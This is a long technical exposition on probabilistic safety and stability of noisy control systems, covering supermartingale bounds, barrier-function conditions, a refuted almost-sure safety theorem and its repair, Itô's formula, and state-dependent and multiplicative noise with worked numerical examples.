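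Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, use this kind of reshaping to design controllers under normally distributed noise. They pass a barrier function h through a decreasing, non-negative function Φ. If the average of Φ(h) doesn't rise, Ville's inequality applies to it. The usual non-negative potential is B − h, where B is an upper limit on h. With a suitable Φ, h doesn't need an upper limit, so the method also covers unbounded safe regions, such as all the space outside an obstacle.

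An inequality that the statistician David Freedman published in 1975 also uses an exponential potential, but it doesn't require normal noise. Let S be a supermartingale that starts at 0 and never rises by more than 1 in a step. Suppose also that the variances of its steps, each calculated given the past, add up to at most v over T steps. Then S reaches a level s > 0 within T steps with probability at most

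(v/(s + v))^(s + v) · e^s.

The proof applies Ville's inequality to the quantity exp(γ·S − (e^γ − 1 − γ)·A), where A is the sum of the variances so far and γ is a positive number. Under the two assumptions, this quantity is a supermartingale that starts at 1. The formula comes from choosing the γ that gives the smallest bound for the given s and v.

Cosner and colleagues apply Freedman's inequality to a barrier function h under two conditions. Given the present state, the next value of h must never be more than δ below its expected value, and its variance must never exceed σ². The first condition is one-sided because landing above the expected value does no harm. If h also doesn't fall on average, the inequality applies with s = h(x(0))/δ and v = σ²·T/δ².

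If a barrier function h is never above 10, starts at 8 and doesn't fall on average, Ville's inequality applied to 10 − h limits the chance of leaving the safe region to 2/10, or 20 percent. If also δ = 1 and σ = 0.2, then s = 8 and v = 4 over 100 steps, and Freedman's inequality limits the chance of leaving within those steps to (1/3)^12·e^8, or about 0.6 percent.

The advantage of Freedman's bound depends on the noise and the horizon. If σ is 0.4, the bound over 100 steps rises to 18 percent. If σ is 0.2 but the horizon is 1,000 steps, it rises to 47 percent, while Ville's bound remains 20 percent over any horizon. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as good as Ville's whenever h(x(0))·δ ≥ σ²·T and h(x(0)) is below the upper limit of h by at least about 2.6·δ. They point out that these conditions are stricter than necessary. The example with the 0.6 percent bound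 fails the second condition, because h(x(0)) is 8 and the upper limit is 10, yet Freedman's bound is still better there.

The bounded-surprise assumption excludes normally distributed noise when h is, for example, a distance, because the noise could then push h arbitrarily far below its expected value. If the noise is bounded, the worst-case reasoning from the previous section also works, and Freedman's inequality adds a bound on the probability of the bad cases. Cosner and colleagues tested the inequality on x(t+1) = 0.99·x(t) + w(t), with three kinds of noise that never exceed 1 in size. From a start at x = 0, the worst case after 100 steps is x ≈ −63, but their bound on the probability of falling below −50 within that time is about 0.02 percent.

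Over 400 steps, the same bound on the chance of failure is 98 percent. The true chance is tiny, because x settles into a distribution with a standard deviation of about 4. The bound gets looser over time because it multiplies the starting margin by 0.99^T, as though the pull towards zero mattered only when it reduces the margin. Simulated failure rates stayed below the bounds, often far below.

In the same 2024 work, Cosner and colleagues simulated a simplified two-legged robot that had to walk around a circular obstacle. They defined h as the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit, so the version of Ville's inequality that uses B − h did not apply. They compared Freedman's bound with 5,000 trials at several noise levels, but did not test the method on a physical robot.

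### Limiting the risk of each step

Another approach drops averages and limits the probability of a bad step directly. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, require that from every safe state

P(h(x(t+1)) ≥ α·h(x(t))) ≥ 1 − p,

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. Each step from a safe state then ends in a safe state with probability at least 1 − p, so the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least (1 − p)^T. To guarantee 95 percent over 100 steps, p may be at most 0.051 percent.

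How hard this is to achieve depends on what we know about the noise. If we know only the mean and variance of h(x(t+1)), Mestres and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Markov's. The expected value of h(x(t+1)) must then exceed α·h(x(t)) by √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, which is about 44 for p = 0.051 percent. If h(x(t+1)) is normally distributed, about 3.3 standard deviations are enough. They also give conditions that use recorded samples of the noise instead, but these guarantees hold only with a stated confidence because the samples might be unrepresentative. They tested their controllers on a four-legged robot in simulation and on hardware.

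*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) presents a method that requires only quantiles of the noise, the values it exceeds with given probabilities. The barrier functions are piecewise affine, so each piece requires a quantile of just one weighted sum of the noise components. This works for any distribution, including those without a finite variance. The noise must still be independent from step to step, and the user must know or estimate quantiles far out in the tail, where data are scarce.

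A limit on the risk per step can also be very pessimistic, because it treats every step as if it started from the worst state. In the running example with normal noise, the worst state is the edge of the region. From x = 10, the system leaves in one step if w exceeds 1, which happens with probability 2.3 percent. The formula (1 − p)^T then guarantees only a 10 percent chance of staying for 100 steps. But even a system that starts at the edge has a probability below 3 percent of leaving within those 100 steps, because the pull towards zero soon moves it away from the edge. The exponential potential takes this pull into account.

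### Reaching a target before leaving

Lasting noise rules out the strict mean-decrease condition only near the resting point. In the running example with noise variance 0.25, V = x² falls on average when 0.19·x² > 0.25, which means |x| is above about 1.15. If we only need the system to reach a target around zero before it leaves the safe region, we can end the analysis when it reaches the target and ignore the noise inside it.

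Let the target be |x| ≤ 2 and let the system start at x = 5. Until the system reaches the target or leaves the region, V is a supermartingale that starts at 25, so the chance that the system leaves first is at most 25/100, however long the run lasts. Outside the target, V also falls by at least 0.51 per step on average. Since V starts at 25 and cannot go below 0, the expected time until the system reaches the target or leaves the region is at most 25/0.51 ≈ 49 steps. A *reach-avoid certificate* combines these two arguments: the first limits the risk of leaving, and the second shows that the system cannot stay between the target and the boundary forever.

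*Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026) extends the idea to systems that move randomly between contacts and that a controller can influence only at contacts, such as a kicked ball. The potential is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe set. It falls on average between contacts and doesn't rise on average at a contact. The system then reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ, with no limit on the number of contacts.

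In one test, the ball has to cross a 16-metre field with three obstacles, and λ = 20 gives a guarantee of 95 percent. A policy that ignored the obstacles caused 68 collisions in 200 simulated episodes, but none when a filter replaced the kicks that failed its safety checks.

In another test, with a probe drifting through debris, Xia and Cosner could compute the true probability of success from each position. Their certificate guaranteed at least an 80 percent chance of success in 93.6 percent of the area where the true probability was that high.

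If there is a time limit, the potential can depend on the number of steps left. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a separate function for each number of remaining steps, and each function underestimates the probability of success. Simple functions such as polynomials rarely satisfy the equation that links the exact functions from one step to the next, so the method allows a small error at each step and subtracts the sum of the errors from the guarantee. An error of 0.001 per step lowers the guarantee by 10 percentage points over 100 steps.

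### When a certificate has to exist

If a search finds no certificate, the system may be unsafe, or the conditions may be too demanding for a safe system to meet. In principle, the conditions for Ville's inequality are not too demanding. Let q(x) be the probability that a system starting at x ever leaves the safe region. Outside the region q is 1, and inside it q(x) equals the average of q over the next states. So q meets the mean-decrease condition, and with c = 1 Ville's inequality gives the exact probability of leaving. As with the converse theorems for systems without noise, constructing this function requires already knowing the answer. In the running example with normal noise, the system is certain to leave eventually, so q is 1 everywhere.

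It is harder to say whether a more usable kind of certificate must exist. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), an overview of the field, describes necessary conditions as a newer and less explored topic than sufficient ones. For discrete-time systems, Xue's *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives both kinds of conditions over an infinite horizon by relaxing the equations that the exact probabilities satisfy. A function that meets these conditions may be discontinuous, which makes it hard to search for. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) addresses this by giving conditions for continuous functions.

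For continuous time, Xue's 2026 paper proves that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the probability of reaching the target safely is strictly above the required threshold. The proof requires a bounded safe region with smooth boundaries, and noise that acts in every direction with at least some fixed strength everywhere between the target and the edge of the region.

In the population model from earlier, suppose the target is X ≤ 0.1 and X starts between 0.7 and 0.9. The exact probability of reaching the target before X = 1 is at least 0.4095. Xue's program certified 0.35 with a polynomial of degree 4 and 0.408 with one of degree 8. If the system's equations are polynomial, a search through higher and higher degrees eventually certifies any threshold below the true probability, but the search never ends if the threshold is above it.

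*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proves a similar result for a wider class of requirements, including that a system return to some set of states again and again. If the requirement holds with probability p, for any ε > 0 there is a certificate that guarantees a probability of at least p − ε.

V can stay level on average if the goal is only to prove that a system reaches its target with probability one. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) combines a non-negative supermartingale V with a second function U, which measures how many steps away the target is. For each r, there must be a fixed positive chance that the system moves to a state with smaller U from any state outside the target where V ≤ r. U must also be bounded on each set of states where V ≤ r.

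A random walk on the whole numbers starts at 5, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, and stops at zero. V and U are both the distance from zero. V stays the same on average, and by Ville's inequality it stays below r forever with probability at least 1 − 5/r. While V is below r, the walk has a chance of at least 1/2^r of going straight down to zero, so the probability that it stays below r forever without reaching zero is zero. Since r can be arbitrarily large, the walk reaches zero with probability one. The paper proves that such a pair of functions exists for every system with countably many states that reaches its target with probability one.

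## Why can a system that is stable on average still leave the region?

Someone who calls a noisy system stable may mean any of four things:

1. The average potential stays bounded: E[V(x(t))] ≤ m at every step t, for some number m.
2. The system is probably inside the safe region at any given step.
3. The system probably stays inside the whole time up to step T.
4. The system never leaves.

The running example, x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t) with safe region |x| ≤ 10, shows how far apart these are. The three kinds of noise below all have mean 0 and variance 0.25. From a start at x = 0, they give x² the same average at every step, but the risk of leaving is very different:

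| | w is +0.5 or −0.5 | w is normal | w is usually 0, but just over 10 in either direction on 1 step in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x² | At most 1.32 | At most 1.32 | At most 1.32 |
| Chance of being outside at a given late step | Zero | About 3 in 10^18 | About 1 in 400 |
| Chance of leaving within a million steps | Zero | At most 3 in 10^12 | Practically 1 |
| Chance of ever leaving | Zero | 1 | 1 |

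If V is at least c everywhere outside the region and its average is at most m, Markov's inequality limits the chance of being outside at any given step to m/c, so the system is probably inside when m is small compared with c. A system that is probably inside can still have an arbitrarily large average, because V can be enormous in a very rare state.

A small chance of being outside the region at each step can add up to a large chance of leaving at some point. If the chance of being outside is at most ε at each step, the chance of leaving within T steps is at most T·ε. How close it comes to T·ε depends on how the failures are spread. If 1 percent of systems leave on the first step and never come back, while the rest never leave, the chance of being outside is 1 percent at every step, and the chance of leaving within a million steps is also 1 percent. But if each step has an independent 1 percent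 chance of being outside, only 37 percent of systems stay inside for 100 steps.

When ε is exactly zero, the sum is zero for any number of steps, so the system never leaves. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) extends this to continuous time. There are too many moments to add up the risk at every one, so the paper adds up the risks at rational times only. This is enough because a continuous path that is outside the region at some moment is also outside at nearby rational times.

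### Why exit is certain in the end

Suppose that from every state in the region, the system has probability at least p > 0 of leaving at the next step. Its probability of staying is then at most 1 − p at each step, regardless of where in the region the previous step ended. The probability of staying for T steps is therefore at most (1 − p)^T, which tends to zero as T grows. Mestres and colleagues use the same expression as a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, because their p is the maximum probability of leaving at any step.

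Normal noise always provides such a p if the region is bounded. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* for a region of radius R whose states would stay inside without noise. A push larger than 2R takes the system out from any of these states, and normal noise produces such a push with positive probability at every step. In the running example, the hardest place to leave from is x = 0, where the push must exceed 10 (20 standard deviations), so p ≈ 5.5 × 10^−89.

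Noise with no upper limit does not guarantee that a system will leave an unbounded region. For example, if the safe region is x ≥ 0 and the noise in the running example is never negative, the system stays inside forever, however large the noise can get. Mestres and colleagues do not require a bounded region, so their claim that exit is certain whenever the noise has no upper limit is false in general.

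Exit can also be certain when the noise is bounded. Suppose w is equally likely to take any value between −1.5 and 1.5. No single push can take the system out from x = 0, but eleven pushes in a row above 1.46 can. The chance of such a run is only about 2 in 10^21, but by symmetry the system has at least that chance of leaving within eleven steps from anywhere in the region. Applying the same argument to blocks of eleven steps shows that exit is certain. The argument does not apply to pushes of size up to 1, because the worst-case calculation for bounded disturbances showed that they can never take the system out, so there is no positive p.

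### When certain exit hardly matters

With normal noise of variance 0.25, x settles into a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.32. Its standard deviation is about 1.15, so the edge of the safe region is 8.7 standard deviations from the mean. x is outside the region on about 3 steps in 10^18. At one step per second, the average wait for the first exit is more than 11 billion years.

The bound (1 − p)^T would allow a far longer wait, about 10^88 steps, because it assumes every state has only the tiny exit probability of the centre. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that exit is certain because a single huge push must come eventually. That is enough for the proof, but in the running example a run of moderate pushes is a much more likely cause. The most likely way out is the noise-free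 decay in reverse. The system climbs from 7.29 to 8.1, 9 and 10 through pushes of about 1.54, 1.71 and 1.9, each between 3 and 4 standard deviations. Someone watching x could see such an exit coming several steps ahead, but often could not if the noise had heavy tails.

These numbers depend heavily on the size of the noise. If its standard deviation doubles from 0.5 to 1, x is outside on about 1 step in 77,000, and if it doubles again to 2, on about 3 steps in 100. Weakening the pull has a similar effect. With a factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9 and the original noise, x is outside on about 1 step in 200. In each of these cases, V still falls on average when x is near the edge and x is still certain to leave eventually, so we can't use either fact to estimate how long x will stay inside.

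For this reason, a useful guarantee must specify a number of steps. Culbertson and colleagues adapt input-to-state stability so that, for any chosen number of steps and any probability below 1, the state stays within a bound for that many steps with at least that probability. The bound depends on the starting point and the noise, and may have to grow with the number of steps. In the running example with normal noise, a system that starts at zero has at least a 99 percent chance of staying within |x| ≤ 6.6 for a million steps, |x| ≤ 7.8 for a billion and |x| ≤ 8.9 for a trillion.

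### Many copies

Even if a single system is very unlikely to leave the region, the chance that at least one of many copies leaves may be large. If each copy independently leaves with probability q during its working life, the chance that at least one of N copies leaves is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a thousand copies, each with a 99.9 percent chance of staying inside, this is about 63 percent.

Even the 11-billion-year wait becomes much shorter when many copies run at high speed. A million copies of the running example, each taking a thousand steps per second, take about 3 × 10^16 steps in a year. The chance that at least one leaves the region in that year is about 8 percent.

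This calculation assumes that the copies receive independent noise. If they all start at the same point and receive the same noise, either all of them leave the region or none do. The expected number of exits is the same as with independent noise, but there are fewer occasions on which any copy leaves. We therefore need to know how the noise in different copies is related before we can turn a guarantee for one copy into a guarantee for all of them.

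### Coming back and staying inside

Many stability proofs for noisy systems require V to fall on average only outside some set C:

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ V(x(t)) − δ whenever x(t) is outside C,

where δ is a fixed positive number. Inside C, V may rise on average, but only by a limited amount. This is a *Foster–Lyapunov condition*, named after Lyapunov and the statistician F. G. Foster. As in the reach-avoid argument, a system that starts outside C with potential V0 reaches C after at most V0/δ steps on average. The same reasoning applies each time it leaves, so it keeps coming back. A set to which the system returns again and again with probability one, from any start, is *recurrent*.

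Culbertson and colleagues prove this for systems in which

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] ≤ (1 − α)·V(x(t)) + φ,

with α between 0 and 1 and φ a constant that depends on the noise. Every level set above φ/α is then recurrent. In the running example α is 0.19 and φ is 0.25, so this covers every level set above about 1.32. From x = 20, their formula limits the expected time to get back to |x| ≤ 10 to about 13 steps. Without noise it would take 7.

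The proof does not limit how often the system leaves the region. The noise that is usually 0 but sometimes jumps just past 10 satisfies the same inequality with the same α and φ. It pushes the system out about once in 400 steps, and the system usually returns one step later. If x is the temperature of a room, this may be acceptable.

Suppose |x| > 10 means a robot has fallen down the stairs. The robot then stays where it is, so the update 0.9·x(t) + w(t) no longer applies outside the region. V stops decreasing there, and the Foster–Lyapunov condition fails. With the jumping noise, the long-run share of time inside the region drops from 99.75 percent to zero, even though nothing has changed inside it. Any proof of return depends on how the system behaves outside the region, where a real system may be hard to test.

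Irreversible exit also means that a system inside the region at step T has never left it. The relevant quantity is then the chance of staying inside for the whole period.

Culbertson and colleagues study this problem in a simulated two-legged walker. Their model describes the walker from one footfall to the next, but only for states close enough to its normal gait, so they bound the probability that it stays within a level set for a given number of steps. The bound drops quickly as the ground gets rougher, even on ground where the walker kept its gait in simulation, so a low bound is weak evidence that the walker will fall.

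### A false proof of safety with probability one

In continuous time, exit no longer seems certain. *Brownian motion*, the continuous-time counterpart of normal noise, moves the state along an unbroken path, so no single push can move it from the middle of the region to the outside. A controller that reacts at every instant might be able to turn the system back before it reaches the boundary.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, claimed that a simple condition was enough. Let the safe region be h(x) ≥ 0. Without noise, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −h keeps the system inside. With noise, h has no well-defined speed, so Clark used its mean speed μ, the expected change of h per unit of time, and required

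μ ≥ −h whenever h > 0.

According to Theorem 3 in Clark's 2021 *Automatica* paper, a system that meets this condition stays in the region forever with probability one.

Like its noise-free counterpart, the condition lets the system move towards the boundary as long as it slows down on the way. But the noise does not shrink near the boundary, so once h is small enough, an ordinary fluctuation carries the system across.

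*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem, using Brownian motion as a counterexample. Clark himself is one of the three authors. Let x be a Brownian motion, let the safe region be x ≥ 0 and take h(x) = x. The mean speed of h is zero, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. Yet if x starts at 1, the chance that it has fallen below zero is 32 percent by time 1 and 92 percent by time 100. This chance tends to 100 percent, so the system is certain to leave the region eventually, although the theorem implies that it never does.

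### Where the proof went wrong

Clark's proof compares h with a second process U, which starts at a small level θ. While h is below θ, U receives the same noise as h and drifts down at the constant rate θ. While h is above θ, U stands still. Below θ, the condition μ ≥ −h means that h falls on average no faster than U, so it seems that U can never get above h. By time t, U has fallen on average by at most θ·t, so by a standard inequality the chance that it has gone below −ε is at most θ·t/ε. A small enough θ would make this chance as small as we like, and h would be safe because it lies above U.

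The proof that U stays at or below h assigns numbers to the times at which h crosses θ and uses induction over the intervals between them. This covers all of time only if the crossing times go to infinity. Once a Brownian path reaches θ, it crosses θ infinitely often in any period starting at that moment, however short. In their example, So and colleagues show that all the numbered crossings after the start therefore happen at the same instant, and the induction never gets past that instant.

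The comparison also leaves out the effect of the path's returns to θ. Each return contributes a vanishingly small amount, but there are infinitely many of them, and their total, called the *local time* of the path at θ, is not small.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already pointed out that Clark's theorem contradicted Wang and colleagues' result that such a system can leave in finite time. They gave a controller that meets Clark's condition but lets the system escape. Wang and colleagues had used the same kind of condition only for a finite period. If h has an upper limit, they obtain a lower bound on the chance of staying inside up to time T, and this bound shrinks exponentially as T grows.

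By late 2023, other researchers had built on the false guarantee, and So and colleagues list five papers that used it. One of these, *Non-smooth Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023), extends barrier functions to regions with corners, which arise when a robot has to meet several safety requirements at once. Three later theorems in Clark's own paper also rely on Theorem 3, including one for systems with noisy sensors. His simulations of agents that had to avoid one another did not reveal the error. Simulations are poorly suited to finding such errors because a limited number of runs cannot rule out a small chance of failure.

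In 2025, *Automatica* published a comment by So and Fan together with Clark's response, *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, in which Clark agrees that Theorem 3 of the original paper is incorrect.

### The repaired condition

Clark's paper also contains a theorem about functions B that tend to infinity at the boundary. If the mean speed of B is suitably limited, B stays finite and the system never reaches the boundary. The theorem is true, but its original proof used the same faulty induction. A new proof by So and colleagues accounts for the local time, and Clark's 2025 reply also contains a corrected proof.

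Taking B = 1/h turns this theorem into a condition on h. Let σ be the strength of the noise in h. The repaired condition is

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²·α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term σ²/h appears because noise raises the average of 1/h even when it leaves the average of h unchanged. For example, if h is 0.1, then 1/h is 10. If h moves to 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability, its average is still 0.1, but the average of 1/h is about 13.3. To compensate, the system needs an inward push of about σ²/h near the boundary, which is 10·σ² at h = 0.1 and 100·σ² at h = 0.01.

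A push that grows without limit near the boundary can still be too weak. So and colleagues consider inward pushes of the form

μ = a·σ²/h^r, with a > 0.

If r is below 1 and the noise does not die out, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability. If r is above 1, or if r equals 1 and a is at least 1/2, the system never reaches it. With σ = 1 and h = 0.01, a push of 1/√h is 10, while the weakest sufficient push with r = 1 is 1/(2·h), or 50. Close to the boundary, the repaired condition requires about twice this minimum.

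The threshold of 1/2 corresponds to Brownian motion in a plane. Wang and colleagues show that, for a particle in Brownian motion in d dimensions, the distance h from a fixed point grows at a mean rate of (d − 1)/(2·h). On a line this rate is zero, and the particle hits the point. In a plane the rate is 1/(2·h), and a particle that starts elsewhere never hits the point, although it comes arbitrarily close to it. A system that meets the condition may therefore never leave the region, without keeping any minimum distance from its boundary.

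Real machines cannot produce unlimited force, but some conditions for keeping a noisy system inside the region require it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a system whose own dynamics push it towards the edge of the region x < 1. Without noise, a control force of about −1 near the edge holds it back, but with constant noise, the force their condition requires tends to minus infinity as x approaches 1. Nishimura and Hoshino find the same problem with their own version of the condition, so they also develop a weaker one that guarantees staying inside only with a stated probability.

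A digital controller updates its force only at intervals and cannot respond to noise between updates. Brownian noise of constant strength therefore gives the system a positive chance of leaving the region in every interval, however strong the force is.

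## What goes wrong when the noise depends on the state?

In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + w(t), the noise w has mostly had the same distribution at every state. Suppose instead that w has mean zero and standard deviation s·|x|, so that it vanishes at zero and grows towards the edge of the safe region. For V = x², one step then gives

E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t)] = (0.81 + s²)·x(t)².

The potential falls on average only if s² is below 0.19, or s is below about 0.44. Above that value, the mean-decrease condition fails at every state except zero, although the pull towards zero is as strong as before.

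### The term that noise adds

*Itô's formula*, named after the mathematician Kiyosi Itô, gives the effect of noise on any smooth potential. If the state moves by a small amount d, then

V(x + d) ≈ V(x) + V′(x)·d + ½·V″(x)·d².

Suppose that in a short time h the state moves by f(x)·h on average, with variance g(x)²·h. The average of d² is then g(x)²·h plus a term in h², which is negligible when h is small. Averaging both sides and dividing by h gives

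mean change of V per unit of time = V′(x)·f(x) + ½·g(x)²·V″(x).

The first term is the change in V without noise. The second raises V where V curves upwards, as x² does everywhere, and lowers it where V curves downwards, as √|x| does on either side of zero. The extra term σ²/h in the repaired barrier condition comes from applying this formula to 1/h.

With several state variables, the noise term becomes ½·tr(Σ(x)·∇²V(x)), where Σ(x) is the covariance matrix of the noise, ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives of V, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For the earlier potential V = x² + 20·y², the term is the variance of the noise in x plus 20 times the variance of the noise in y. A potential that curves sharply in some direction is therefore very sensitive to noise in that direction.

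*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) uses the formula to study how a language model learns that k continuations of a text are equally likely. V is the variance of the model's scores for these continuations, and it should be zero. The training signal reduces V in proportion to V's current size, but the noise term stays positive whenever k is above 1. The average of V settles at a·(k − 1)/(2·k), where a is the learning rate, so it never reaches zero unless the learning rate falls.

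### Noise near the centre and near the edge

Let s be 0.5. At x = 1 the noise then has standard deviation 0.5, the same as the constant noise in the earlier sections. A step from the edge raises V from 100 to an average of 106, but someone who measured the noise at x = 1 and assumed it was constant would expect V to fall to an average of 81.25. If the noise is normal, the chance of leaving the region in that step is 42 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the constant noise.

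Training a neural network produces noise of this kind. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of data. At a minimum, the slope and curvature of the loss differ between batches, and the differences in curvature matter more the farther the weights are from the minimum. In *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020) derive from this that the variance of the gradient near a minimum is a quadratic function of the weights. Quadratic curves fit their measurements on two convolutional networks well, and the lowest points of these curves are close to the minimum.

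If a network fits every training example exactly, the noise at the minimum can be zero. *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors* (2026) points this out for linear models with squared loss, where the variance of the gradient scales with the remaining errors. A measurement at the minimum would then find no noise.

*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports that when the weights of OLMo2 language models were perturbed at random, without training, the gradient noise grew with distance from the initial weights. The models had 100 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters, and the growth exponent was higher in larger models. Because the distances were measured from the initial weights, we can't infer how the noise grows around a trained model.

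The noise can also change during training. Deep linear networks learn the components of their task one after another, and the noise peaks before the network learns each component, according to *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026). A single measurement late in training would miss these peaks.

### The verdict depends on the potential

With s = 0.5 and normal noise, the average of x² grows by 6 percent per step, but the average of |x| falls by about 9 percent, so |x| is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts at x = 1 then has at most a 10 percent chance of ever leaving |x| ≤ 10, a guarantee that someone who tried only x² would not have found.

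The continuous-time version of this system is

dx = −x dt + σ·x dB,

where dB stands for Brownian noise. Itô's formula for V = |x|^p gives

mean change of V per unit of time = p·(−1 + (p − 1)·σ²/2)·V.

The average of |x|^p, called the *p-th moment*, therefore tends to zero exactly when (p − 1)·σ²/2 is below 1. For x² this requires σ² < 2. The population model in the section on averages had σ² = ½, which makes p = 5 the borderline case. This is why x⁵ gave the exact probability there.

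Elgrou, Rhandi and Salhi (2026), in *Long-Time Stability Analysis for Stochastic Evolution Equations with Multiplicative Noise*, prove the same kind of condition for quantities that vary over space, such as the temperature along a rod. In their condition, the rate at which the system decays without noise replaces the number 1. They also show that if the p-th moment decays exponentially, so does every lower moment down to the first, so requiring a higher moment to decay is a stricter test.

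Individual paths behave differently from these averages. The equation has the solution

x(t) = x(0)·exp(−(1 + σ²/2)·t + σ·B(t)).

B(t) typically grows only like √t, so the term in t dominates and almost every path converges to zero, whatever σ is. This is called *almost-sure stability*, while *moment stability* concerns averages over paths. With σ = 2, the median path shrinks like e^(−3t) and the average of |x| like e^(−t), but the average of x² grows like e^(2t). This growth comes from a few paths with very large excursions, which become rarer over time but increase in size fast enough to outweigh their rarity.

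A path that converges to zero almost surely can still leave the safe region on the way. If p = 1 + 2/σ², the average of |x|^p stays constant, and the chance of ever reaching |x| = 10 is exactly (|x(0)|/10)^p. With σ = 2, that chance is 3 percent from x = 1 and 85 percent from x = 9.

Noise can even make an unstable system converge. If the pull toward zero in the equation becomes a push away from it, giving dx = x dt + σ·x dB, then |x| grows when there is no noise, but almost every path tends to zero once σ² exceeds 2. *Stability for the stochastic heat equation with multiplicative noise via finite-dimensional feedback* (Hernández-Santamaría, Le Balc'h and Peralta, 2026) gives the corresponding conditions for heat flow, where such noise makes mean-square convergence harder and almost-sure convergence easier. Paths can still leave the region before they converge. In the one-variable equation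 with σ = 2, the average of √|x| is constant, and 32 percent of the paths that start at 1 leave the region by reaching |x| = 10.

Hernández-Santamaría and colleagues remove the conflict with a controller that acts on finitely many wave patterns of the temperature. The controller makes the mean square decay at any sufficiently high rate the designer chooses, and almost every path then decays at least as fast.

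### Bounded noise that produces unbounded states

Noise proportional to the state amounts to a random factor. Replace the constant 0.9 in the running example by a factor A(t) that is 0.4 or 1.4 with equal probability, independently at each step:

x(t+1) = A(t)·x(t) + w(t),

and let w be +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability. The mean factor is still 0.9 and all the noise is bounded.

A system that starts at zero never gets beyond |x| = 5 with the constant factor. With the random factor, it reaches 11.9 after seven steps if A is 1.4 and w points outwards in each of them. The probability of such a run is at least 1 in 16,384 from any state in the region, so the system is certain to leave eventually, and the expected wait is at most about 115,000 steps.

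The average of A² is 1.06, so each step multiplies the average of x² by 1.06 and adds 0.25. If x starts at zero, this average reaches 3.3 after 10 steps and about 1,400 after 100. Yet the distribution of x converges to one with infinite variance, because over many steps the product of the factors shrinks to about √(0.4·1.4) ≈ 0.75 of its size per step.

A theorem that the mathematician Harry Kesten proved in 1973 gives the shape of the tail. Buraczewski, Damek and colleagues (2013), in *Large deviations for solutions to stochastic recurrence equations under Kesten's condition*, state a version for a single variable that Charles Goldie later proved. The pairs (A, w) must be independent from step to step and have the same distribution each time, with A positive. The further conditions are:

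1. E[log A] is negative and E[log⁺|w|] is finite, where log⁺ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. This makes the distribution settle down.
2. For some α > 0, E[A^α] = 1.
3. E[A^α·log A] and E[|w|^α] are finite.
4. The possible values of log A are not all whole-number multiples of a single number.
5. No state x satisfies A·x + w = x with probability one.

Then, in the limiting distribution, the probability that |x| exceeds r is close to C·r^(−α) for large r, where C is a positive constant.

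In the example, condition 2 becomes 0.4^α + 1.4^α = 2, which gives α ≈ 1.74. Condition 4 holds because no whole-number power of 0.4 equals a whole-number power of 1.4, except when both exponents are zero. Far out in the tail, doubling r divides the probability by only about 3.3. The variance is infinite because α is below 2.

A run of n factors of 1.4 has probability 1/2^n and multiplies the state by 1.4^n. Growing from 1 to r takes log r/log 1.4 such factors, which have a combined probability of r^(−2.06), a power law in r. Runs that include some factors of 0.4 can also reach r, which lowers the exponent from 2.06 to 1.74. As Buraczewski and colleagues stress, large values here come from products of many factors, without any single large shock.

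If A never exceeds 1, products of successive factors cannot grow, and the state has light tails when w does. But even a small chance that A exceeds 1 can give the state a power-law tail. *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations* (Rhee, Ryu and Seo, 2025) shows that the mean time to leave |x| ≤ R then grows roughly as R^α, so widening the safe region delays exit relatively little.

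In this example, we can still prove return using the potential |x|. Its average after one step is at most 0.9·|x| + 0.5, so it falls on average whenever |x| is above 5. The same argument with V = x² fails at every distance from zero.

### When the mean grows and the paths shrink

Now suppose the factor is 0.5 or 1.6 with equal probability, and there is no w. The mean factor is 1.05, so the average of x grows by 5 percent per step. But one step with each factor multiplies x by 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so almost every path shrinks to zero.

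If every path starts at 1, the average after 100 steps is about 131, while the median is about 0.000014. Only 2.8 percent of paths are above 1 by then, and about 1 in 300 is above the average. A simulation with a few dozen runs would probably show only decay.

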